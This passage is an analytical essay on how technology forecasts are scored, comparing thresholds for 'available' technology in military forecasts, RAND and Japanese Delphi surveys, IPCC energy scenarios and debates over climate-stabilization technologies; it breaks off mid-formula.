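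The team gave vague terms fixed meanings. "On the market" meant that customers could buy the product, "significant" meant more than 15%, and "soon" meant within one to five years. "Will", "likely" and "probably" all meant a chance above 60%, and the team treated them as predictions that the event would happen. It excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could" because it considered them too close to even odds. Fixed meanings make the scoring consistent, but a forecaster who wrote "significant" may have meant 50%.

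The team used each forecast's wording to decide whether a technology's existence was enough to make the forecast true. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because developers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. The lexicon treats "by the year 2000" as a prediction for 2000 itself, so a technology predicted in 1967 to exist "by the year 2000" had to arrive between about 1990 and 2010. If it arrived in 1985, the forecast would count as a failure even though the technology was available by 2000. The rule therefore measures how well forecasters pick a date, not whether the technology arrived by that date (T ≤ H). By this measure, 12 of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* (37.5%)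 succeeded, but the 32 include forecasts about population and the labour force.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios (Kahn and Wiener's method) | 128 | 31% |
| Expert sourcing (asking specialists) | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess, for comparison | – | 21% |

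Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but the figures support this only for trends, models and scenarios, not for expert sourcing. She tested each method by assuming it was at least as good as guessing and looking for strong evidence against that. The experts scored 17%, against 21% for guessing. She did not find strong evidence that they were worse, but that does not show they were better. In a second run on all 435 forecasts, the experts' result would have been unlikely (p = 0.04) if they had been as good as guessing.

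The ranking of the methods also depends on a few documents. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and half of the validated quantitative ones came from a United Nations study of urban population, which changes more predictably than most technologies.

Success rates hardly varied with the length of the forecast. They were 34% at ten years, 34% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond 20. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and almost ten years in a 33-year one. In Mullins's tables, a random guess has a 12% chance of success for a ten-year forecast and a 35% chance for a 33-year one. Kahn and Wiener's 37.5% success rate over 33 years is therefore barely better than guessing, while the ten-year forecasts did much better than guessing.

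The team also rated how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 41% needed at least a moderate amount. The documents with the lowest success rates generally had no forecasts that needed a lot of interpretation, so vagueness does not seem to be the main reason forecasts failed. However, the figures leave out forecasts whose outcome the team could not establish, and those may well have been among the vaguest.

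### Military forecasts and partial credit

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory chose a threshold before they scored any forecasts. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), they took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. They removed qualifiers such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" and turned each statement into a plain claim about 2020.

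They rejected the extent of fielding as a measure because armies often don't field a new weapon until they have a military need for it. A forecaster who is right about the engineering would then be wrong merely because no war broke out. Kott and Perconti instead counted a statement as entirely true if, anywhere in the technologically developed world, one of three conditions held by 2020:

- a system had reached TRL 8, at which the actual system has passed its qualification tests
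- somebody offered it for sale
- somebody had it in operational use, even as an experiment

They did not require TRL 9, because success in real missions also depends on whether there are any missions.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, and each statement received at least four grades. They could give partial credit: 0 for not true at all, about 0.2 for somewhat true, 0.5 for half true, about 0.8 for mostly true and 1 for entirely true. For example, the statement that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors got 0.5 from most of its graders. Partial credit is meant for systems that perform one predicted function but not another, perhaps because nobody wants the second any more. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade rather than the average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. Only ten of the 81 statements received a final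 grade other than 0 or 1.

The average grade was 0.76. Depending on what counts as a correct forecast, the same 81 statements give several different success rates:

| What counts as correct | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A grade above 0.5 | 59 | 73% |
| A grade of 0.5 or more | 66 | 81% |
| A direction of research that has advanced and is still active | 72 | 89% |

The last of these is very lenient, since research can stay active for decades without producing anything that works. As in Albright's results, forecasts about information technologies scored higher than those about physical ones. Statements about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

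Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more succeeded. Much of that difference could come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues, who included Mullins, applied Mullins's 30% rule, so a forecast could fail because the technology arrived too early. Kott and Perconti accepted any arrival date up to 2020, counted a single qualified system as enough, and accepted half-true statements. They also excluded the vaguest statements before scoring. Neither study counts important technologies that nobody predicted, a gap that Kott and Perconti acknowledge in their own work.

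### Is it fair to count deployed weapons?

Mine-resistant vehicles illustrate Kott and Perconti's objection. South African forces used them in the 1970s, but the United States bought them by the thousand only from 2007, after roadside bombs had killed many of its soldiers in Iraq. Anyone who judged the technology by the number of American vehicles in 2000 would have mistaken a lack of demand for immature technology. However, one of the 81 statements is that such vehicles "will be widely used". A test that requires only one qualified system is too easy for that forecast, because wide use was part of the prediction.

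Kott and Perconti reason that once a war creates the need, an army can put a qualified system into production. But readiness levels don't cover cost or quantity, and production may still prove slow or too expensive. A weapon may go unfielded because nobody needs it, or because it costs too much or breaks down too often. Neither a count of units nor a readiness level is enough to tell which.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use deployment as a measure of technical progress, but deployment is still the right measure for a forecast of what soldiers will carry or face. It is also weaker for consumer products, where people who ask whether something will be available usually want to know whether anyone will sell it to them. A forecaster can deal with both questions by splitting the probability:

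P(fielded by H) = P(ready by H) × P(fielded by H, given that it is ready by H)

Suppose that a weapon has an 80% chance of reaching TRL 8 by 2035 and, if it does, a 40% chance that some army will field a thousand by then. The overall chance of a thousand in the field is 32%, so the technology is probable at the first threshold but only possible at the second. A research manager deciding what to fund mostly needs the 80% figure, while an officer planning a defence against the weapon needs the 32% as well. If the forecast fails, readers can also tell from the separate estimates whether the forecaster misjudged the engineering or the demand.

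## Delphi surveys: separate dates for working technology and ordinary use

Japan's government similarly asks experts for two dates in its technology forecasts, one for when a technology will work and one for when Japanese society will use it. It uses the Delphi method, a way of questioning a group of experts without letting them meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s.

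The National Research Council defines Delphi surveys by their anonymity, controlled feedback and statistical summary of the group's answers. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, usually giving reasons. The organizers send everyone an anonymous summary, and each expert can then revise their answer. The rounds stop after a planned number, or once the experts agree or their answers no longer change. The result is usually a median, the answer with half of the experts on either side. Anonymity prevents one forceful person from swaying the rest and lets experts change their minds without losing face. Critics object that the pressure to agree suppresses minority views, which may be the most informative.

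### What RAND asked in 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe an early Delphi survey with six panels, on subjects from scientific breakthroughs to future weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, with 14 or 15 replies per round on average.

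The open question about "feasible" breakthroughs in the science panel's first round produced a list of 49 items. In the second round the experts gave a probability that each item would happen in each of several periods. From these, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert saw an even chance of success. For "reliable weather forecasts" the median year was 1975, with a quarter of the experts' years falling before 1972 and a quarter after 1988. This spread shows how far the experts disagreed with each other but not how sure each one was, so Gordon and Helmer also asked in a later round for the year by which the probability would reach 90%.

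The forecasts therefore had dates and probabilities, but their thresholds depended on the wording of each item:

| Wording | Threshold |
|---|---|
| "Automated language translators" | None |
| "Reliable weather forecasts" | Reliability, without a figure |
| "Economically useful desalination of sea water" | Cost, without a figure |
| "Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines" | Extent of use, without a figure |
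| Ocean farming that produces "at least 20% of the world's food" | A share |
| A permanent Moon base, with "10 men" for an "indefinite stay" | A number of people and a duration |

Seven of the 31 items on the science panel's final list mention cost or economic usefulness, and five of the 25 on the automation panel's list begin with "widespread use". A laboratory demonstration would not meet these criteria, but they don't set a precise threshold. In the 1950s, desalination was useful enough for Kuwait to build plants, but hardly any farmer could have afforded the water.

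Gordon and Helmer noticed the problem during the survey. When the experts disagreed widely about an item, they sometimes suspected the wording and changed it for the next round. They give the results for two of the items:

| Round | Chemical control of heredity: median (quartiles) | Personality-changing drugs: median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
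| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The heredity item began as "chemical control over heredity". By the fourth round it covered only some hereditary defects and required only "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)". The drugs item, by contrast, ended up requiring "widespread and socially widely accepted use" of drugs that were neither narcotics nor alcohol. The median date for the drugs item moved 67 years earlier, and the interquartile range for both items shrank to 20 years.

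The new wording may not account for all of these changes. Gordon and Helmer only conjecture that it helped to narrow the ranges, and they are even less sure about its effect on the medians. The panels were small, and their membership changed between rounds. The experts had also seen each other's answers and reasons, which tends to narrow the range even when the wording stays the same.

### Japan's surveys: from four stages to two dates

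Japan ran its first national Delphi survey in 1970–71 and has repeated the exercise about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the education and science ministry, now runs it. The early surveys asked for one date per topic and put the stage into the topic itself, using a small set of standard terms:

- "elucidation", when scientists understand the principle or phenomenon
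- "development", when developers reach a technical goal or complete a prototype
- "practical use", when the first real use begins
- "widespread use", when the technology has become common

Naming the stage in each topic was a large improvement on "automated language translators", because an expert who read "practical use of" at the start of a topic knew that a prototype was not enough. But each topic named only one stage, so a date for practical use didn't show when the technology would become common. Readers could find the time between the two only if the survey included the same technology twice, once for each stage.

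NISTEP began asking for two dates for the same topic in the eighth survey, in the mid-2000s. In the eleventh, from 2019, it defined the technical date as when the topic is achieved scientifically and technically "somewhere in the world, including Japan", and the social date as when it is realized in society in Japan. Experts could answer "already realized", by 2025, a five-year period up to 2050, or 2051 or later. The survey had 702 topics, and 6,697 experts answered the first round and 5,352 the second.

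On the six-stage scale, the technical date falls around the laboratory demonstration or the prototype. The social date comes after the first sale, but it is harder to place because the definition of "realized in society" doesn't specify a number or share of users. It could mean use in a few hospitals or in most homes.

The two dates also refer to different places, so the gap between them can include the time a technology takes to spread between countries as well as the time from laboratory to market. Suppose that an American company proves a new drug in 2027, American doctors prescribe it from 2028 and Japanese doctors from 2032. The gap is five years, but four of those are the delay between American and Japanese use. For a technology that Japanese firms develop at home, all five years might be the time from laboratory to market.

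There is a statistical trap as well. If a survey publishes the median of each date, the difference between the medians need not be the gap that a typical expert expects. The five experts in this table are invented:

| Expert | Technical date | Social date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2041 | 14 years |
| B | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years |
| C | 2031 | 2034 | 3 years |
| D | 2036 | 2039 | 3 years |
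| E | 2038 | 2042 | 4 years |
| Median | 2031 | 2039 | 3 years |

The published medians would be eight years apart, although four of the five experts expect a gap of three or four years. Five-year answer periods make the gap even less precise. An expert who chooses 2031–2035 for the technical date and 2036–2040 for the social date could have a gap of anywhere from one to nine years in mind. A published gap of two or three years is therefore uncertain in size, and a gap of ten years is much more informative.

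The twelfth and latest survey covers 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055, and asked its questions in two rounds between June and September 2024 (NISTEP, 2024). *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, an article by the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai, reports that more than 4,700 experts took part (小岩井, 2026). The experts could choose which topics to answer, so not every date is based on answers from all of them.

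Koiwai lists the topics that the experts rated most important for Japan. The first, with a score of 1.95 out of 2, is an increase in the rate at which battery manufacturers reuse resources. As he lists it, the topic has no figure for the rate, so one expert could give a date for an increase of a few percentage points and another could give a date for nearly complete reuse. Separate technical and social dates do not solve this. Another of the top five is a system that detects when a river embankment is about to fail and warns people. This topic describes a testable task, but it sets no limit on how often the system may be wrong.

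Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the rounds of the tenth survey and found that the second round brought opinions closer together, especially on timing. For around 20% of topics, the predicted date was two or three years later in the second round. This shift is small compared with the gap between a prototype and ordinary use.

A separate NISTEP questionnaire comes close to distinguishing "probable" from "possible". *第12回科学技術予測調査* (黒木 2025), a conference paper by Yutaro Kurogi of NISTEP, explains that respondents name both technologies they expect somebody to realize and technologies that would bring large changes but whose feasibility is still unknown. Three rounds produced more than 2,300 answers. The second category resembles "possible", but it records a lack of knowledge rather than a judgement that the odds are below even.

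### How many early forecasts came true

Japan has checked its old topics more systematically than most forecasters have. Assessors give each topic one of three main grades: "realized" if its content has come about, "partly realized" if some of it has, and "not realized" if none of it has. The grades don't specify how much must have come about for a topic to count as partly realized. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of these checks by the Institute for Future Engineering in Tokyo, gives the results about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. The last column is calculated from these results, with half a point for each partly realized topic.

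| Survey | Realized | Partly realized | Not realized | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

Whether Japanese experts became worse at forecasting between 1971 and 1991 depends on whether partly realized topics count as successes. After 20 years, 10% of the topics in the fifth survey had been fully realized, and 68% had been realized at least in part. The institute's remark that these results were worse than those of the first survey is true only of fully realized topics. With partly realized topics included, the fifth survey did slightly better, at 68% against 64%.

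*過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), a NISTEP article on whether the forecast technologies had become real, reports that roughly 70% of topics from all five surveys had come about at least in part by 2010. The article takes this as evidence that the method is reasonably reliable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grades describe a topic's state on the day of the check, regardless of the date the experts had predicted. A technology that arrived fifteen years late counts as realized, while one expected after 25 years does not count at a 20-year check, even if it is on schedule. The article also finds that topics with early predicted dates came true more often, so the experts could at least tell nearer technologies from more distant ones, although topics with early dates also had longer to catch up.

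A later check, described in 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covered the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, all from the 1990s. Assessors made a first judgement, then looked for public evidence on the topics they considered realized. They sent experts a questionnaire on the topics whose status nobody could establish objectively, and settled the final grades in meetings. The status of these topics was still unclear after about 25 years, which suggests that the early wordings left a lot open to interpretation.

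### RAND's two scales

RAND returned to the same distinction four decades after Gordon and Helmer, but with grades instead of dates. RAND's *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006), which Richard Silberglitt and colleagues wrote for the US National Intelligence Council, rates applications of technology on two scales. Technical feasibility is the likelihood that an application will be possible as a commercial product by 2020. It has five grades: highly feasible, feasible, uncertain, unlikely and highly unlikely. Implementation feasibility covers everything else that helps or hinders use, such as demand, cost, infrastructure and regulation. It has four grades, from lowest to highest:

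1. The application has only a niche market.
2. It may meet a need in a medium or large market, but it raises significant public policy issues.
3. It meets a strong need in a medium market and raises no such issues.
4. It meets a strong need in a large market and raises no such issues.

RAND gave genetically modified crops its top technical grade and its second-lowest grade for implementation, which puts them under its heading for applications that are technically feasible but "less likely to be implemented widely". The technical grade was hardly a forecast, because farmers had grown such crops commercially since 1996 and planted about 100 million hectares of them in 2006. The crops were already available under almost any threshold, and the open question was how far they would spread. By 2019 farmers in 29 countries planted about 190 million hectares, and modified varieties covered more than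 90% of the land under maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States. Farmers in the European Union grew only one type of modified maize, mostly in Spain. RAND's low grade for implementation looks right for Europe but wrong for the United States, and nobody can judge it for the whole world without a number for "widely".

Cheap autonomous housing, meaning affordable homes that supply their own energy, has the opposite profile. RAND considered it unlikely to be technically feasible by 2020 but gave it the top grade for implementation, under the heading "would be implemented widely if available". This is a conditional judgement, like P(fielded by H, given that it is ready by H), although RAND's grades can't be multiplied as probabilities can.

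The second scale oddly combines market size with controversy, so a machine that a few dozen hospitals need and nobody opposes gets the lowest grade. RAND calls its ratings "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", meaning that they do not describe a single future or timeline. That fairly describes the study as a whole, but "highly feasible by 2020" still has a horizon and a rough probability, and readers will treat it as a forecast.

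### Can technologists predict use?

Most people who answer Delphi surveys are technologists, who know how to build a machine but may know little about who will want it. NISTEP (2024) addressed its twelfth questionnaire to people with specialist knowledge of science and technology. One of its eight fields covers social issues and includes the humanities and social sciences, but the survey does not try to recruit the customers, insurers or local officials who will decide whether to adopt most of the other technologies.

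The 1964 survey provides some evidence for this worry. When Gordon and Helmer asked their population panel what would drive birth and death rates, the experts disagreed most about how far people would accept birth control and agreed much more about when it would be available. The space panel agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attribute to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. Experts can agree about such dates partly because they are reporting their own plans, but no such timetable exists for the behaviour of millions of customers.

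However, disagreement is not the same as error, and the Japanese checks partly point the other way. In the 2010 article, technical problems were the most common reason that topics had not come about. If the experts had understood the engineering and misjudged only the public, the most common reasons would probably have been cost and lack of demand. But this comparison is biased toward technical problems, because a technology that never works cannot fail in the market, and many of the early topics asked only about development or first use. The evidence supports treating the social date as less certain than the technical date, but it does not show that the technical date is reliable.

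One remedy would be to ask different people for each date. Engineers could estimate when a home-care robot will work, and nursing managers and insurers could estimate how long after that a thousand homes would have one. None of the surveys described here does this, so it is unclear whether it would improve the estimates.

### What a date for use takes for granted

A social date also depends on assumptions about prices and government policy, which are usually unstated. The 2010 article lists both cost and technical problems as frequent reasons for failure in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans. Energy and transport were also among the fields with the lowest realization rates. In these fields, governments pay for much of the equipment or set the rules for it.

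The 1964 space panel's dates were in part forecasts of the US budget, a subject on which rocket engineers have no special knowledge. The panel considered a "temporary lunar base" for two men for a month, as well as the permanent one for ten. American astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but none stayed longer than about three days, and the landings ended in 1972. Engineers might have managed a month-long stay in the following decade if the funding had continued.

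Priorities can also change soon after a survey. In 2019 Japanese experts gave an importance score of 1.00 to an ultralight sensor that would quickly detect whether someone has a particular infection and can pass it on. When NISTEP asked again in 2021, after COVID-19 arrived, the sensor scored 1.44 and ranked sixth among all topics. Koiwai reports only the importance scores, but any date for use that experts gave in 2019 must have assumed that year's funding and urgency.

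The government that reads a national survey's forecasts can also change the outcome. NISTEP conducts its surveys to inform Japan's science and technology plans, and it asks the experts which policies would help to realize each topic. A forecast of a late date may prompt a subsidy that makes the technology arrive sooner. Gordon and Helmer had already listed self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies among the possible objections to their method.

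A forecaster can make the assumption visible by giving a probability for each policy. Suppose that a heating technology has a 70% chance of reaching a thousand homes by 2035 with a subsidy and a 20% chance without one, and that the chance of a subsidy is 40%. Then

P(T ≤ H) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40,

and the technology is possible but not probable. An expert who silently takes the subsidy for granted will answer 70% and call it probable, while one who assumes that no subsidy will come will answer 20%. A Delphi survey would record a wide disagreement between them and might spend another round trying to narrow it, although they agree completely about the technology and about how buyers would respond to the price.

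## Energy technologies: which ones already exist

For more than twenty years, energy researchers have disagreed about whether existing technologies could stabilize the climate. Much of the disagreement is about the threshold for calling a technology available. A technology can exist as a prototype, a pilot plant or an established industry, and some researchers count it as available only once it could supply a large part of the world's energy.

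### The prototype rule in the IPCC's scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. According to *Prospects for Future Energy Systems*, a section of the IPCC report, users of MESSAGE, a model that represents hundreds of energy technologies, included only technologies already shown to work at prototype scale. Nuclear fusion is therefore missing from all the MESSAGE scenarios, even in 2100.

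The rule set no limit on price, so advanced nuclear reactors, solar power and synthetic fuels from hydrogen or biomass all qualified, even where they were uneconomic at the energy prices of the time. The IPCC also points to the mixed record of energy forecasts. In the 1960s American engineers tried to develop nuclear-powered aircraft, and enthusiasts expected nuclear electricity to become "too cheap to meter". But forecasters underestimated gas turbines derived from jet engines. Requiring a prototype reduces the risk of overestimating new technologies but raises the risk of underestimating them, since the model cannot include anything that people invent later in the century.

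The rule is also inexact. It excludes technologies without a working prototype, but under the explanation of what qualified, physical feasibility "at least on a laboratory or prototype scale" is enough. Fusion is a borderline case by the laboratory standard. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, which showed that the reaction worked, but the machine used more power than that and generated no electricity.

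The model's "advanced nuclear/other" category covers new reactor designs and other future zero-carbon power technologies. In the B2 scenario, which makes conservative assumptions about technology, this category produces 89 exajoules in 2100, more than any other technology group the IPCC lists. (The world used about 350 exajoules of primary energy in 1990.) The modellers explicitly excluded fusion, but the category could still include unnamed technologies that might not have had prototypes either.

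A technology that qualified could still go unused in a scenario. Fuel cells that run on coal produce nothing in B2 in 2050 or 2100, but they produce 205 exajoules in 2100 in a coal-intensive scenario where they cost less. Wind power produces 11.5 exajoules in B2 in 2050. Actual world wind output had already reached about 9 exajoules in 2024.

### Pilot plants and terawatts

*WG III Mitigation*, a 2001 technical summary from the IPCC's next assessment, reports that in most models "known technological options" could stabilize carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 550 parts per million, 450 or even less. The concentration was then about 370. A glossary in the IPCC's *Working Group III* report defines these options as technologies that "exist in operation or pilot plant stage today", and excludes new ones that need drastic breakthroughs.

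A pilot plant is a small working version of an industrial plant, so this threshold is close to a prototype and well short of ordinary use. The claim covers "the next 100 years or more" and includes neither a price nor a probability. The IPCC did say that using the options would require social, economic and institutional changes.

Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, and 17 colleagues argued in *Science* in 2002 that the IPCC had misjudged how ready the technologies were. They estimated that by the middle of the century the world would need 15 terawatts of emission-free power to stabilize atmospheric carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million, or 25 terawatts to stabilize it at 450, according to Rutgers University's *World Energy Analysis for Stabilizing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. Fossil fuels supplied about 10 terawatts at the time, according to NASA's *Energy for a Greenhouse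 Planet*, the abstract of a talk on the same research. The team judged each energy source by whether it could supply such large amounts of power and whether companies could commercialize it on a large scale.

In MIT News' *Aggressive energy research needed to curb global warming*, Hoffert called for energy sources that could produce up to three times the power the world then used, and said these technologies "simply don't exist, either operationally or as pilot projects". His wording is almost the same as the IPCC's definition, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Hoffert knew that wind turbines, solar panels and reactors were in operation. He meant that no technology could supply tens of terawatts, and a pilot project cannot show whether one could. One solar plant proves that panels make electricity, but not that the world can manufacture, pay for and connect millions of times as many.

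Howard Herzog, an MIT engineer and one of Hoffert's co-authors, added a price condition. In the same article, he said the world needs revolutionary change to cut emissions "while maintaining energy prices at comparable levels to today". He also said the technology to capture and store carbon dioxide already exists, but nobody will adopt it without an economic incentive. For carbon capture, he was using the lower threshold that the IPCC had used for everything. In *Planning for future energy resources*, a letter to *Science*, Swart, Moreira and colleagues (2003) defended the IPCC and rejected the charge of misperception.

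### Pacala and Socolow's wedges

In 2004 the ecologist Stephen Pacala and the engineer Robert Socolow, both at Princeton University, took the other side in *Stabilization Wedges*, arguing that humanity could solve the problem for the next half-century "simply by scaling up what we already know how to do".

Pacala and Socolow started from world emissions of about 7 billion tons of carbon a year, which on past trends would reach 14 billion by 2054. Staying on course for about 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide would mean holding emissions at 7 billion tons a year for the 50 years to 2054. On a graph, the gap between the rising line and the flat one is a triangle with an area of ½ × 50 × 7 = 175 billion tons. They divided this triangle into seven "wedges". Each wedge is an activity whose avoided emissions grow from zero to 1 billion tons a year by 2054, for a total of 25 billion tons. They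 listed 15 options that could each provide at least one wedge, including efficient cars, wind power and less ploughing.

Pacala and Socolow set a much stricter threshold than the IPCC. Every option had to be past the laboratory and demonstration stages. In their abstract, they say "many" of the options already work somewhere at full industrial scale, but in their conclusion they say all 15 do. The difference matters for carbon capture at power stations, because no large power station captured and stored its carbon dioxide in 2004. Pacala and Socolow relied on examples of the separate parts. Hydrogen plants already used the capture chemistry, and Norway's Sleipner project injected carbon dioxide removed from natural gas into rock under the North Sea. The first large coal-fired unit to combine the parts, at Boundary Dam in Canada, opened in 2014.

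The four positions differ in more than what has to exist:

| Position | What must exist today | What it must achieve | Horizon | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC scenarios, 2000 (MESSAGE) | A working prototype | No set amount | 2100 | No limit |
| IPCC assessment, 2001 | A plant in operation or at pilot stage | 550 or 450 parts per million, or less | 100 years or more | No limit |
| Hoffert and colleagues, 2002 | A source able to supply terawatts | 15 to 25 terawatts without emissions | About 2050 | Herzog: close to today's |
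| Pacala and Socolow, 2004 | Industrial-scale use somewhere | Seven wedges | 2054 | Not the focus, but carbon would need a price |

Hoffert could therefore be largely right, and so could Pacala and Socolow. Solar power counted as an existing technology in 2004 if the threshold was industrial production, but not if it was the capacity to supply a terawatt, since the world had only about 3 gigawatts of panels. Keeping emissions flat would also leave the world burning about as much fossil carbon in 2054 as in 2004. In Pacala and Socolow's simple model, emissions then have to fall by about two thirds over the following 50 years. They agree that this would take revolutionary technologies and that research on them should start at once.

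Pacala and Socolow chose the shorter horizon deliberately. In *Wedges reaffirmed*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Socolow recalls that most others looked a century ahead. He and Pacala said existing technologies would not have been enough over that period.

The remaining dispute is whether existing industries could grow fast enough by mid-century, and at what price. Answering that requires a forecast, and "can solve" and "don't exist" are both poor forecasts because neither includes a probability.

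### What industrial scale did not predict

Twenty years later, we can check how well industrial-scale use in 2004 predicted growth. The table uses Pacala and Socolow's figures for 2004 and for one wedge. The doubling time is how quickly use would have had to double to reach the wedge in exactly 50 years.

| Option | In 2004 | Needed for one wedge | Doubling time needed | Around the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
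| Solar panels | 3 gigawatts | 2,000 gigawatts | 5.3 years | About 2,000 gigawatts |
| Wind power | 40 gigawatts | 2,000 gigawatts | 8.9 years | A little over 1,100 gigawatts |
| Nuclear power | About 350 gigawatts | 700 gigawatts more | 32 years | Hardly changed |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 1 project of Sleipner's size | 3,500 such projects | 4.2 years | Capture capacity equal to about 45 |

Solar capacity was growing by 30% a year in 2004. At that rate it would have taken 25 years to reach 2,000 gigawatts, but it took only about 20. Nuclear power was by far the most established of the four and needed the least growth, but it barely grew. Meeting an industrial-scale threshold showed that each technology worked, but it didn't help predict which ones people would build.

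Solar capacity counts toward a wedge only if it displaces coal power and goes beyond what the world would have built anyway. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement reached about 10 billion tons of carbon in 2024, close to the rising line that the wedges were supposed to prevent. This does not refute Pacala and Socolow, who had said what the world could do, but their article would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast.

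IPCC (2007) described both sides and added a third view, that existing technology is sufficient and the question is how much money societies would have to take from other goals, such as health care and education. On this view, new technology matters because it lowers the cost. The IPCC also noted that a technology at the pilot stage is not commercially available and cannot reduce emissions in the short term, though it may later. The "known technological options" of 2001 included such technologies, which was reasonable for a claim about a century but would have been misleading for one about a decade.

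### What must be proven: the parts or the whole grid?

A similar dispute broke out in 2017 over electricity systems that run entirely on renewable sources. Ben Heard and colleagues reviewed 24 published scenarios and concluded that none of them had shown such a system to be feasible. They called something feasible if it was technically possible "with current or near-current technology", and used "viable" for what was also affordable and acceptable to society. Their criteria asked whether each study had

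- used a plausible forecast of demand
- simulated supply at short time steps and through extreme weather
- worked out the transmission lines it would need
- provided the services that keep a grid's voltage and frequency steady

The best study scored four points out of a possible seven.

Brown, Bischof-Niemz and colleagues (2017), in *Response to 'Burden of proof'*, answered that today's technology can meet all of these criteria at low cost. They have a good point that a low score reflects what a study covered more than what a grid can do. For example, a study that leaves out voltage control is incomplete, but engineers may still know how to control the voltage.

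Both groups wanted technology that was proven at a large scale, or close to it. Wind turbines, solar panels, long transmission lines and the spinning machines that steady a grid met this test, since all were in ordinary use well before 2017. But no large country had run for a year on wind and sunlight alone, so the system as a whole had not been proven at that scale. Norway and Iceland get nearly all their electricity from renewable sources, but mostly from water and underground heat, which are much easier to control. South Australia now gets about 70% of its electricity from wind and sunlight, supported by gas plants and a connection to the neighbouring state.

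It is reasonable to want proof that the whole system works, because parts that work separately can fail together, as they did in South Australia in September 2016. Storms brought down transmission lines, several wind farms cut their output because of their protection settings, and the entire state lost power. However, the operators could fix the settings with fairly ordinary engineering. Requiring a full-scale example would also mean that no new kind of grid could be called feasible until somebody had built one. When France decided in 1974 to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power, no other country had done so.

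A sensible compromise would be to ask how far a proposal goes beyond the largest working example. In the terms of NASA's rule for its space telescope, the question is whether going from 70% to 100% requires engineering or new technology. The answer may depend on the place, since a sunny region with many dams has an easier task than a cold, flat one whose demand peaks in winter.

Brown and colleagues also accuse Heard's team of confusing feasibility with viability. Many of the 24 studies use models that search for the cheapest system, and Heard's team sometimes reported the result as something the system "required". In one case, Heard's team reported that a system required 100 gigawatts of nuclear power, but the modellers had assumed that capacity from the start because the plants already existed. A more expensive system might have worked without it. Brown and colleagues also treat the cost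 of new power lines as a matter of viability. European grid expansion up to 2030 would cost about €80 billion, or perhaps €8 billion a year, which is around 2% of what Europeans spend on electricity.

Brown and colleagues then apply the test of maturity to nuclear power, which Heard's team had favoured elsewhere. They argue that uranium is finite and that nuclear power would eventually have to rely on unproven technologies. The usual candidate is the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. Russia has two large ones that supply its grid, the older since 1980. Breeders easily meet the IPCC's prototype rule, and arguably a test of industrial-scale use "somewhere", but two reactors in one country are weak evidence that the rest of the world could rely on them. Each side thus set a higher threshold for the technology it doubted than for the one it favoured.

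### The share of emissions cuts that depends on new technology

In 2021, the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a plan for net-zero emissions by 2050 in which almost half of the emissions reductions in 2050 came from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. In the 2023 edition, about 35% came from technologies not yet on the market.

The threshold here is roughly the first sale, and the result depends heavily on the time horizon. In the same 2021 plan, most of the reductions up to 2030 came from technologies that customers could already buy. The result also depends on the target. Net zero is far more demanding than the flat emissions Pacala and Socolow aimed for, so a large share for new technology in 2050 does not contradict their conclusion.

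The IEA presented the fall from almost half to 35% as a sign of innovation, but the share can fall for three reasons. Companies can start selling a technology that used to be a prototype. The modellers can rely more on technologies that were already on the market. Or the agency can move a technology into a higher class even though the technology hasn't changed.

The size of each effect is easy to calculate if the agency publishes its classifications. Let w be a technology's share of the emissions cuts, and let u be 1 if the technology is not yet on the market and 0 if it is. The total share that depends on new technology is S = Σwu. Between a first and a second edition it changes by

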